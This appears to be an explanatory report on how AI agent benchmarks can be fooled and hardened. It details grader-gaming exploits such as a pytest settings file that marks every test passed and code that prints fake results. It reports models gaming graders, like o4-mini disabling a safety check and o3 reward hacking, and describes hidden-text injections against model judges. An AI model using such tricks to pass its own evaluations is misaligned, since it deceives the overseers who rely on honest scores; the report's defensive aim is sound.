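A benchmark author can prevent most impossible tasks by requiring a working solution for each one before including it. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. Requiring solutions would take a lot of work for ExploitGym, because proving that a vulnerability is exploitable means writing the exploit. Deleting every task that no model has solved takes less work, but it also removes the hardest solvable tasks, which are the ones that would reveal a new ability. A compromise is to keep the unsolved tasks in a separate set, run them with less reasoning time and closer supervision, and leave them out of the main score.

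Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point, a correct report that the task is impossible earns c, and anything else earns 0. If the agent thinks the task is impossible with probability q, and would solve a possible one with probability p, it does better by reporting when

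cq > p(1 − q).

If c = 0.5, the agent might start with q at 0.22, the unsolved share of ExploitGym, and p at 0.3. Reporting is then worth 0.11 points and continuing is worth 0.23, so the agent should keep working. After a long search without progress, q might be 0.6 and p 0.1. Reporting is then worth 0.30 points and continuing is worth 0.04.

The reward has to be modest. With c = 1, an agent with p = 0.3 would score higher by giving up whenever q exceeded 0.23, so the test would underestimate what it can do. The evaluator also needs some tasks that are certain to be impossible, for example because someone has fixed the vulnerability. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an agent has made a correct report or given up too early.

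## Getting a high score by fooling the grader

A contestant that can influence the grader does not need the answers to get a high score. CAISI uses the term "grader gaming" for solutions that score highly without doing the intended task, which other researchers often call "reward hacking". Grader gaming is possible because a grader checks something narrower than what the evaluator wants. In a coding test, the evaluator wants the agent to fix a bug, but the grader checks only whether certain tests pass, and the agent can sometimes make them pass without fixing the bug.

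Grader gaming can distort a score even more than leaked answers do, because leaked answers often cover only some of the questions, while the same grading program usually scores every task in a benchmark. If a contestant can fool the grader on a share λ of the tasks and has a true success rate of s, the score is S = λ + (1 − λ)s. If one trick works on every task, λ is 1 and the score is 100%, whatever the value of s.

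### How one patch passes every SWE-bench test

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's code. The grading program starts a container, a sandbox that holds the project and the software it needs. It applies the patch, restores the official test files and runs the tests, using the testing tool pytest for many projects. It then reads the results from the text the test run printed.

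CAISI saw all five models it examined edit test files, but this never helped them because the grading program restored the originals. However, the program restores only the files on an official list. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang and colleagues show that a patch can add a new settings file, which pytest loads automatically. Nine lines in that file make pytest report every test as passed. The same patch received credit for solving all 500 tasks without fixing any bugs.

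Here the grader relies on a report from inside the container, where the contestant's code is running. Security engineers would say that the trust boundary, the line between what a contestant can change and what the grader relies on, is in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the grading program. The repaired program rejected patches that added such settings files, required the printed results to have the proper form, and counted a run without results as a failure. The next attack hid its code in an ordinary source file that the project loads when it starts. This code printed passing results in the proper form and ended the run before any real test began, which faked a pass on 400 of the 500 tasks. A ban on certain file names can't stop this attack, because the agent being tested is supposed to write ordinary source files.

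The repair of SWE-bench Pro went further by blocking network access, making the working folder read-only and moving the results parser outside the container. The share of the 731 tasks that an attack could fake fell from 100% to 23%. Those 171 tasks were all among the 266 from Python projects, so the attack still worked on 64% of the Python tasks. The parser still read text that code inside the container could print.

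A full repair has to move the grading decision outside the container, which should run only the submitted code. A grader outside sends the code inputs, receives its outputs and decides whether they are correct, so the code can no longer write its own grade.

### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

To look for such flaws automatically, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark. They reviewed past incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes:

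| Class of flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the tests in the container with the submitted patch |
| Answers within reach | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench executes some final answers as Python code |
| Model judge follows instructions in the answer | WebArena pastes the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
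| Loose text matching | WebArena accepts a long list of numbers if the right one is in it |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench does not count a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Grader relies on output the agent could have written | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| Unnecessary permissions | An AgentBench container can control other containers on the same machine |

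BenchJack audits a benchmark in three stages. It first maps how the benchmark works, including which program computes the score and where the agent's output reaches that program. It then scans the code for each class of flaw and records the location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it builds an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any task, runs it and improves it. The exploit must use the official evaluation program and an ordinary agent setup. It may not change the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

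The audit found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how easily someone could fake a score. The table shows how many tasks BenchJack faked, before any repair and again after one round of repairs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faked at first | Faked after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 | 400 |
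| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 | 171 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 241 | 228 |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 369 | 29 |
| WebArena | 812 | 812 | 52 |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 | 3,487 |
| AgentBench | 903 | 300 | 135 |

Wang and colleagues call nine of the ten scores near-perfect. The exception is AgentBench, where the exploit worked on only one of five task types. Some exploits obtained the answers instead of fooling the grader. On MLE-bench, BenchJack reconstructed the hidden answers, and on WebArena it opened a file of reference answers in the agent's own browser.

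The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the number of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Testing the repairs with the old exploits alone would have made nearly all the benchmarks look safe. On SkillsBench, for example, the repair deleted suspicious program files below a certain size, so the next exploit added comments to make its files larger. On Terminal-Bench, the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that started them.

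Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on the four benchmarks where repairs had worked best: SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were hackable, and none were in OSWorld and WebArena. Wang and colleagues describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of the other three, but AgentBench started at 33%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was both attacker and defender, so a result of zero shows only that Claude Code found no more tasks it could hack.

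The same team published an earlier audit in April 2026 with different totals. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), that audit covered eight benchmarks, and its exploits scored 100% on five, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. The May paper covers ten benchmarks and leaves out GAIA, and its OSWorld exploit works on every task. Because the two sets of benchmarks overlap, adding the totals would count OSWorld twice.

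### Possible fakes and actual fakes

BenchJack shows that a contestant could fake these scores, but it provides no evidence that any published score is fake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using the exploits in ordinary runs, and that some exploits may be hard for a model to create. BenchJack could also study the grader's code and had no other task, whereas an agent in an ordinary test has a bug to fix and often can't see the grader.

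CAISI searched transcripts from 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks for test overfitting, meaning code that passes the tests but clearly would not work as a real fix. It found five cases, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which added one percentage point to that model's score. In one case, a safety check in the program failed because some entries overlapped. The task description suggested removing the overlap, but o4-mini disabled the check instead. CAISI found no cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

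Other tests have had far higher rates. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that o3 gamed the grader in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. According to Buntz, METR saw rates of up to 100% on certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

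Zhong and colleagues also measured how well models cheat when asked to. They gave three models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not read the grader's code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models variously installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the program that lists resolutions with one that printed the three expected lines.

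*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, puts the count at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, and only the count for the overlapping Terminal-Bench collections changed, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers handled duplicate tasks. The newer model Claude Opus 5 did much better, fooling the grader at least once in three attempts on 87% of 102 selected Terminal-Bench tasks. Newer models may therefore easily fool a benchmark that resisted older ones.

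Researchers can also measure how often agents cheat without being told to. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two shortcuts in 89 tasks, a hidden solution and readable test files, and records whether an agent uses them. This gives a reliable count for those shortcuts, but it counts an agent that cheats in any other way as honest. To reduce such cases, the benchmark uses version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, whose developers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review.

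### Graders that reward bad work

Many graders give credit for wrong or missing work even when nobody tries to fool them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test of agents. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into 43 items, including some on how developers should report weaknesses they can't fix. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked with it, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

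Hand-written tests often accept wrong solutions because they cover too few cases. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the checklist project, reports that adding tests to SWE-bench Verified changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on its leaderboard. KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, compares the code's output with a reference on random numbers. Its tests varied only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points.

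Keyword matching can accept an answer that contains the right words along with wrong ones. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, gave credit on some tasks to an agent that printed the whole database. After BenchJack's repairs to WebArena, the same answer, containing every whole number from 0 to 999 and words such as "yes" and "no", still passed 52 tasks. A model used as a judge can also make mistakes. In WebArena, one accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a route that takes 63 minutes.

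τ-bench also rewarded doing nothing. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, but an agent that never reads the request leaves the database unchanged too. Such an agent scored 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. If an agent can complete a share s of the possible requests and does nothing otherwise, it scores 0.38 + 0.62s. With s at only 20%, that is 50%.

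Deleting the impossible tasks would fix the score, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents follow the rules. A better solution is to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow. If an agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, an agent that does nothing scores zero.

Cybersecurity tests have a similar problem, because a grader often checks only the effect of an attack, not how the agent achieved it. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes CVE-Bench tasks in which an attacker extracts data from a web application by making its database pause and measuring the delays. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires agents to extract particular data, and their success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

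In another type of task, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept solving one of the harder tasks. The agent was contacting the server directly instead of making the application do it. When the developers blocked all traffic except the application's, success rates fell by up to 10%.

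CAISI found more cases in its own non-public version of CVE-Bench. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a vulnerability to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, which was all the grader checked. Several models found ways around the same few tasks. The test was meant to measure skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, and flooding a server takes much less of that skill, though a real attacker might not care how the server went down.

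Faulty graders can also make agents look worse than they are. In the browser section of OSWorld, the grader looked for page elements that the live websites had since changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Evaluators can avoid this by testing agents on saved copies of the websites.

### Building a grader that is hard to fool

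The most important rule is to grade outside the contestant's environment. Across the ten benchmarks they repaired, Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the grader read came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. Zeng and colleagues measured how much separation helps. They had software copy the agent's output to a new sandbox for grading, and then ran repeated rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones they used for the final test. The table shows the share of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks on which Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts:

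| Claude Opus 5's instructions and access | Original | Separate grader | Separate grader after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, without seeing the grader's code | 87.3% | 47.1% | 17.6% |
| Cheat, with the grader's code | 100% | 99.0% | 71.6% |
| Solve the task honestly | 96.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Separation helps most when the usual attack is to tamper with the grader. When Opus 5 did not have the grader's code, separation reduced its success from 98% to 8% on KernelBench, but only from 99% to 77% on SETA, a set of automatically generated system administration tasks. A separate grader can still accept a fake if it checks only superficial signs that the agent did the work.

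The evaluator also has to control what is copied into the grading sandbox. In one of the tasks, the software at first copied the whole project folder, so the agent's altered tests replaced the real ones. It is safer to start from a clean copy of the project with the official tests and add only the files that the task requires the agent to change. SWE-bench Verified instead keeps everything the agent submitted and restores a short list of files. But a list of permitted files can be too short. One proposed repair left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed, and Zeng and colleagues noticed only because they had a model solve the task again.

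The grader should treat anything it receives from a submission as untrusted. It should read answers as data in a fixed format and never run them as part of its own program. If a submission is itself a program, it should run under a separate account that can't write to the results. A crash or an empty result should count as a failure. Terminal-Bench originally gave full credit when its list of test results was empty.

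Hiding some tests makes it harder to write code that satisfies only the tests. Hidden tests should use different inputs from the visible ones, so that a memorised list of outputs fails. The results for Opus 5 suggest that secrecy helps most when the grader is already good. On the original tasks, the model succeeded 87% of the time without the grader's code and 100% with it. After separation and repairs, the difference was much larger, 18% compared with 72%. This evidence is indirect because the experiment revealed the whole grader rather than a few of its tests.

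Hidden tests will reject correct work if they require anything that the task description leaves out, as many did in SWE-bench Verified. They also stop being useful once they get into training data. For a similar reason, CVE-Bench now generates its secret values at the start of each run, from a seed that evaluators should change and keep private.

Before release, the developer should run a null agent, which submits nothing. Under Wang and colleagues' 30-item checklist, a task is flawed if this agent scores above zero on it. The test takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. The developer can test for loose matching just as easily with an agent that gives the same long list of common answers to every question.

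An adversarial agent takes more work. Zhong and colleagues use three roles: a hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer repairs the grader, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. Their experiment on KernelBench shows why the solver is necessary. To save time, they checked each repair against a single reference solution. After the last round, the success rate of known attacks had fallen from 62% to zero, but the grader also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had blocked a standard function that the task instructions recommend but the reference solution did not use. When they relaxed two of the defences, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and the attacks still failed.

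Even with a model acting as the solver on Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Zeng and colleagues later added a review of each repair and a replay of known honest solutions. With these checks, 91% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 93% on the original benchmark and 71% without any checks on repairs. A grader that rejects everything can't be fooled, so developers should report the honest pass rate next to the attack rate.

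None of this stops a developer who controls the software around the model from using it to pass in the answers. Automatic graders also can't check some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The benchmark's developers would have to give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

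## Using people as graders

A person who reads the submitted work can check things that a test script can't, such as whether a bug fix suits the rest of the program or whether the key step of a proof is true. Many tasks that people grade, such as designing a logo, have no single correct answer, so contestants also have less to steal. Code that makes a testing tool report success doesn't fool a grader who opens the file and sees that the work is missing.

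Human graders need new problems, just as grading programs do, because a copied proof is still correct. They also need enough time and expertise to find mistakes, and things unrelated to the task can sway their judgment.

### Code that passes the tests

METR has twice compared automatic tests with people's judgement of the same code. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that could have been merged into the projects' code without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about passing code. Even if half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, all four in a sample of four would be unfit about 6% of the time. The reviewers also discovered that the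 agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub in several runs, and they excluded those runs.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness, so a model with a merge rate of 34% has a corrected rate of 34/68, or 50%. Merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores after this correction, and 35 points lower without it.

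The correction is imprecise because the 68% share comes from only 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of 13 points. A raw merge rate of 34% could therefore mean a corrected rate anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The study is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't fix the problems if a maintainer pointed them out.

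METR also checked for the opposite error, using 31 patches for 27 tasks that had all failed the tests. The maintainers would have merged a failed patch for only one of these tasks. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in its audits therefore seem to have had little effect here, although 27 tasks are too few to be sure.

### Freelance work

Many kinds of work have no automatic tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and games, each with its instructions, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. The researchers keep 230 of them private.

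Graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. Three graders judge each project independently, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The standard error of that score is about 3 points, so the rise is too large to be explained by chance or by a small change in the graders' standards. Smaller differences mean much less, such as the one between Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), which is about one project.

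Graders know which work is the professional's, so someone who expects AI work to be poor may look harder for faults in it. Graders may also miss faults, since they spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each judgement. This was probably enough in 2025, when some agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones. But better work has less obvious faults, and Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less often as agents improved. They suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

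### Proofs

Someone has to read a proof to grade it, because an argument can reach a true conclusion through a false step. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent competitions, uses people to grade proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), its researchers Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues evaluated models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. Four graders with olympiad experience prepared a marking scheme for each problem and practised on three problems from the year before. Two of them graded each proof independently, at first without knowing which model had written it. The best model earned 30% of the points, and most earned less than 5%.

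However, the team added the four highest-scoring models later, when the grading was no longer fully anonymous. Three of the four came out after the problems were public. The original models' low scores are therefore better protected against leakage and bias than the four highest scores.

Grading research mathematics requires specialists. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written proofs for First Proof. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each proof to two or three referees. One proof relied on a theorem nearly identical to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper that does not contain it, which all three referees noticed. Another proof applied a result everywhere although it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would find this error hard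 to isolate.

Referees also noticed that three systems had solved a problem by adapting a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, without properly crediting him for the argument. The proofs still passed because First Proof gave the greatest weight to correctness. Schwartz had expected that a system might adapt his paper, so this was not necessarily leakage. Still, graders who notice copying need a rule for whether it affects the score.

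### What makes a human grade reliable

Graders should not know whose work they are judging. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, reports that the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition did not know that some entries came from AI, while the Putnam graders knew they were grading AI work but not which model had written it. The Putnam arrangement is enough for a fair comparison between models, but it gives weaker support for the claim that one system's score of 86% would have placed it among the top three human contestants, because the graders may have treated AI proofs more strictly or more leniently than human ones.

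The organiser should also fix the standard before anyone sees the entries, so that graders can't adjust it to suit a favourite. For olympiad proofs, the standard can be a list of steps and the points for each. A trial run is important because small wording problems in the USAMO 2026 marking schemes caused much of the disagreement between human and model graders. Where a list of points doesn't work, graders need a precise question. First Proof's referees had to decide whether a gap in a proof was minor or major, so the organisers asked them whether they would trust an expert's fix without checking it.

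At least two people should grade each entry, so that the organiser can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all entries fail. In the Remote Labor Index, graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Suppose each grader accepted 4% of the projects. Two graders who picked their 4% at random would still agree 92.3% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

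κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 94.4% observed agreement and 92.3% expected by chance, kappa is (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If graders accepted 41% of the projects, chance agreement would be only 52%, and the same 94.4% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

For grades on a scale, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.76. A one-point difference between the grades of two individual proofs therefore means little, even when experts have graded them.

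A majority vote of three removes many errors if the graders err independently. If each grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad work, the majority wrongly accepts 0.7%. Across 240 projects, that still means one or two false successes, which matters when the best agent has only six successes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore audited every success. But auditing only successes can't find good work that graders wrongly rejected, and those errors matter more as agents improve.

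### The margin of error for 200 judgements

Suppose graders compare the work of two models on 200 different tasks and prefer model A in 110 cases, or 55%. For a share p of n independent judgements, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.55 and n = 200, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points. Model A's true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 62%, so the models may well be equally good. Model A would need 114 wins out of 200 to show a clear lead. If it keeps winning 55% of the time, the organiser needs about 380 comparisons to rule out a tie.

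The calculation assumes that each judgement is on a different task. If four graders each judged the same 50 tasks, their verdicts on each task would tend to agree, so the 200 judgements would provide less information. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same task, they provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent judgements, and the margin grows to 10.9 points. Adding graders reduces mistakes about each task, but testing whether a model's lead would hold on other work requires more tasks.

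### Style, cost and changing standards

Graders may prefer a longer or more polished answer even when it is no more correct. The experts who graded USAMO 2026 consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. That helps the reader, but it should not earn points in a test of correctness. First Proof told its referees to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however badly the model had written it. The organiser can also ask graders to grade correctness and presentation separately.

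Polished writing does the most harm when the work is wrong. First Proof's referees repeatedly saw proofs that explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. A hurried grader could mistake the detail for care. Experts are the best protection against this, but they are expensive. Even ordinary trained graders need 137 hours per agent to judge each of 240 projects three times, at 11.4 minutes per judgement. First Proof needed 30 mathematicians to grade systems that included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which had attempted all ten problems for $117.

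Graders' standards can also drift between rounds, as new graders join or as people get used to better AI work. Organisers can measure this drift by adapting METR's use of 47 human patches. They can mix some entries from an earlier round into the new one, without telling the graders, and compare the old and new grades. If the old entries now get 5 points less on average, the standard has probably become stricter.

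### Rigged votes

Open platforms such as Chatbot Arena get judgements from the public at low cost, but they can't choose their graders. Someone who wants to promote a model can try to recognise its anonymous answers, for example by a typical phrase, and vote for it every time. Suppose a model wins half of 3,000 honest votes. Another 100 fake votes in its favour raise its share of wins to 51.6% and its rating by about 11 points. LMArena estimates that a developer can gain about as much by testing 50 private variants.

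Random pairing makes it harder to rig votes on a particular model. If a platform chooses evenly among 100 models, each appears in only 2% of comparisons, so someone would have to go through about 5,000 comparisons to cast 100 fake votes on one model, though a script could do this. The operator can require accounts, limit votes per account and look for voters who almost always favour one company, but someone with many accounts can cast only a few votes from each. A closed panel of named graders is much easier to protect, though its members' tastes may differ from the public's.

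### Models as judges

A model can grade thousands of entries at little cost and doesn't get tired, but early model judges were poor at grading proofs. Petrov and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. Even with the marking schemes and correct solutions, it gave the model QwQ 23.8 of 42 points, the highest score of any model, while human graders had given QwQ 1.2. The researchers suspected that QwQ's simple attempts were easier for the judge to follow. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the human grades on average, but it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the comparison with human grades justified.

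By 2026, model judges had improved a great deal. For USAMO 2026, the MathArena team used a jury of three models. If their grades differed by more than a small amount, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again. The final grade was the lowest of the three, because model judges tend to be generous. The table shows scores for the proofs of three models:

| Grader | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
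|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury of three models | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

Gemini scored its own proofs 11 points too high and Claude's 19 points too high, so favouritism is not the main explanation. It probably gave flawed proofs too much credit, which raises weak models' scores most and makes them look closer to strong ones.

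The jury and the human reviewers agreed closely partly because of the method. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations, which may have influenced them. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had together found every error. Ospanov and colleagues ran a harder test, using proofs in which people had deliberately inserted subtle errors. None of the 20 models agreed with the two experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Model judges may therefore be accurate enough for ordinary proofs but still miss errors that a determined contestant would try to hide.

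The organiser can also make the judge's task easier. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test asks models to prove statements that are known to be false. The judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have a proof, without checking any mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the judge was almost perfectly accurate.

Unlike a human grader, a model judge may follow instructions hidden in a submission. It receives the submission as text alongside its own instructions, so a contestant can add a sentence instructing it to award full marks, perhaps in white letters that no human reader would see. The organiser should remove hidden text, mark clearly where the submission begins and ends, and test the judge with submissions that contain only such an instruction. Taking the lowest grade from several different models also helps, because the instruction then has to work on all of them. These measures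 may still fail, so a prize should not depend on a model judge alone.

### Combining automatic and human grading

For most contests, the best arrangement is to score every entry automatically and have people review the leaders and a random sample of the rest. The Putnam competition also reviews its leaders, with graders marking all the human contestants' solutions once and then marking the top-scoring ones again. Reviewers should not see names or automatic scores, and they should record their own grade before reading any explanation written by a model judge.

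The review has to include every entry that could win once scores are corrected. If automatic scores can be 10 points too high, reviewing only the top three is not enough when the fourth entry is 2 points behind. The random sample should include solutions that failed automatic grading as well as those that passed, since the grader may have rejected some good ones.

The organiser can then use the sample to correct an entry's score. Let a be the share of its solutions that pass the automatic grader, p the share of passing solutions that people accept, and q the share of failing solutions that people accept. The corrected score is

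ap + (1 − a)q.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of 500 tasks under the automatic grader. People review a sample of its solutions and accept 50 of 100 that passed and 2 of 50 that failed, so the acceptance rates are p = 50% and q = 4%. The corrected score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.04, or 31.6%, with a standard error of about 3 points from the sampling. This takes 150 reviews instead of 500. The organiser has to estimate p and q separately for each leading entry, because an agent that has learned to exploit the automatic grader will have a much lower p than one that hasn't. The rules should also state before the contest opens that the corrected score decides the ranking, so that nobody can choose between the two scores once the results are known.

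## Auditing submissions and transcripts

Graders usually see only the finished work. A copied answer can be correct and a rigged test result can look normal, so someone also has to check how the contestant produced the work. An audit does this after scoring, so it can catch leaks that secret questions, a sandbox and a careful grader failed to stop.

### Rerunning the winners' code

In contests between people, organisers can ask the winners for their code before paying the prize. The easiest check is to rerun the submitted program on the test set. If its predictions differ from the winning ones, someone may have edited them by hand. A match proves little, because a program that contains stolen answers will also reproduce its score.

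The organiser can catch more by retraining, which means discarding the trained model, running the team's training code on the official data alone and testing the result. This removes any answers or forbidden data that the team had stored in the model. Training involves random choices, so the new score will rarely match the original exactly, and the organiser may need several training runs to see how much it normally varies, which is expensive for a large model. Someone also has to read the training code in case it loads extra files.

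The organiser can also test the leading entries on new cases whose answers nobody had during the contest. A lower score may only mean that the new cases are harder, so it does not prove cheating. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, even the best score was much lower on the hidden videos than on the public test set. It is better to compare each team's drop with the others'. If the leading teams lose 3 points on average and one team loses 9, chance is an unlikely explanation for the extra 6, because a score has a standard error of 0.9 points with 2,000 new cases and 80% accuracy. This comparison would probably miss a team that had stolen only enough answers to gain one point.

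Contestants want to know in advance which of these checks to expect. Synced reported that Selim Seferbekov, who later won the deepfake contest, asked on the contest's forum how the organisers would verify that solutions followed the rules on outside data.

### Nine months to find a stolen answer key

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal welfare site, ran a Kaggle contest that ended in March 2019. Contestants had to use a pet's online profile to predict how quickly someone would adopt it. PetFinder.my (2019) reported 2,000 teams and planned to use the winning solutions to help shelters find homes for animals. A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000.

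The test cases were real pets from a public website. According to DataRobot, the team collected data from the site to learn which pets in the hidden test set had been adopted. It encoded the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each row and spread the code that read them across functions with ordinary names. VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* adds that the team used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, to keep the result believable.

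Benjamin Minixhofer, who uncovered the fraud, calculated that without the stolen answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 out of 1 and finished around 100th. VICE gives the winning score as 0.912, but correcting one answer in ten should close only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, which would give roughly 0.48. The 0.912 may therefore not be the score that decided the final ranking.

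Nobody noticed the hidden answers for nine months. Minixhofer, who had finished sixth in the contest, volunteered to help PetFinder.my build the winning solutions into its website, and found the answers while working on BestPetting's entry. The organisers disqualified the team, and Kaggle permanently banned one member, Pavel Pleskov, because the evidence pointed to him as the key party. Pleskov apologised and said he would return the prize money. He also lost his job at H2O.ai, a software company he had joined after the contest.

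Having the code was not enough, because someone had to work closely with it to see what it did. Rerunning it on the same pets would only have reproduced the winning score. Running it on newly listed pets would have made the stolen answers useless, but the organisers would have needed a large sample to distinguish a score of 0.48 from 0.43. Retraining from the official files alone would probably have worked best, because it would have removed the stolen answers. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code. The losing teams had the strongest motive to look for cheating, but most couldn't read the code because the rules required an open-source licence without requiring publication.

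### Having models read the transcripts

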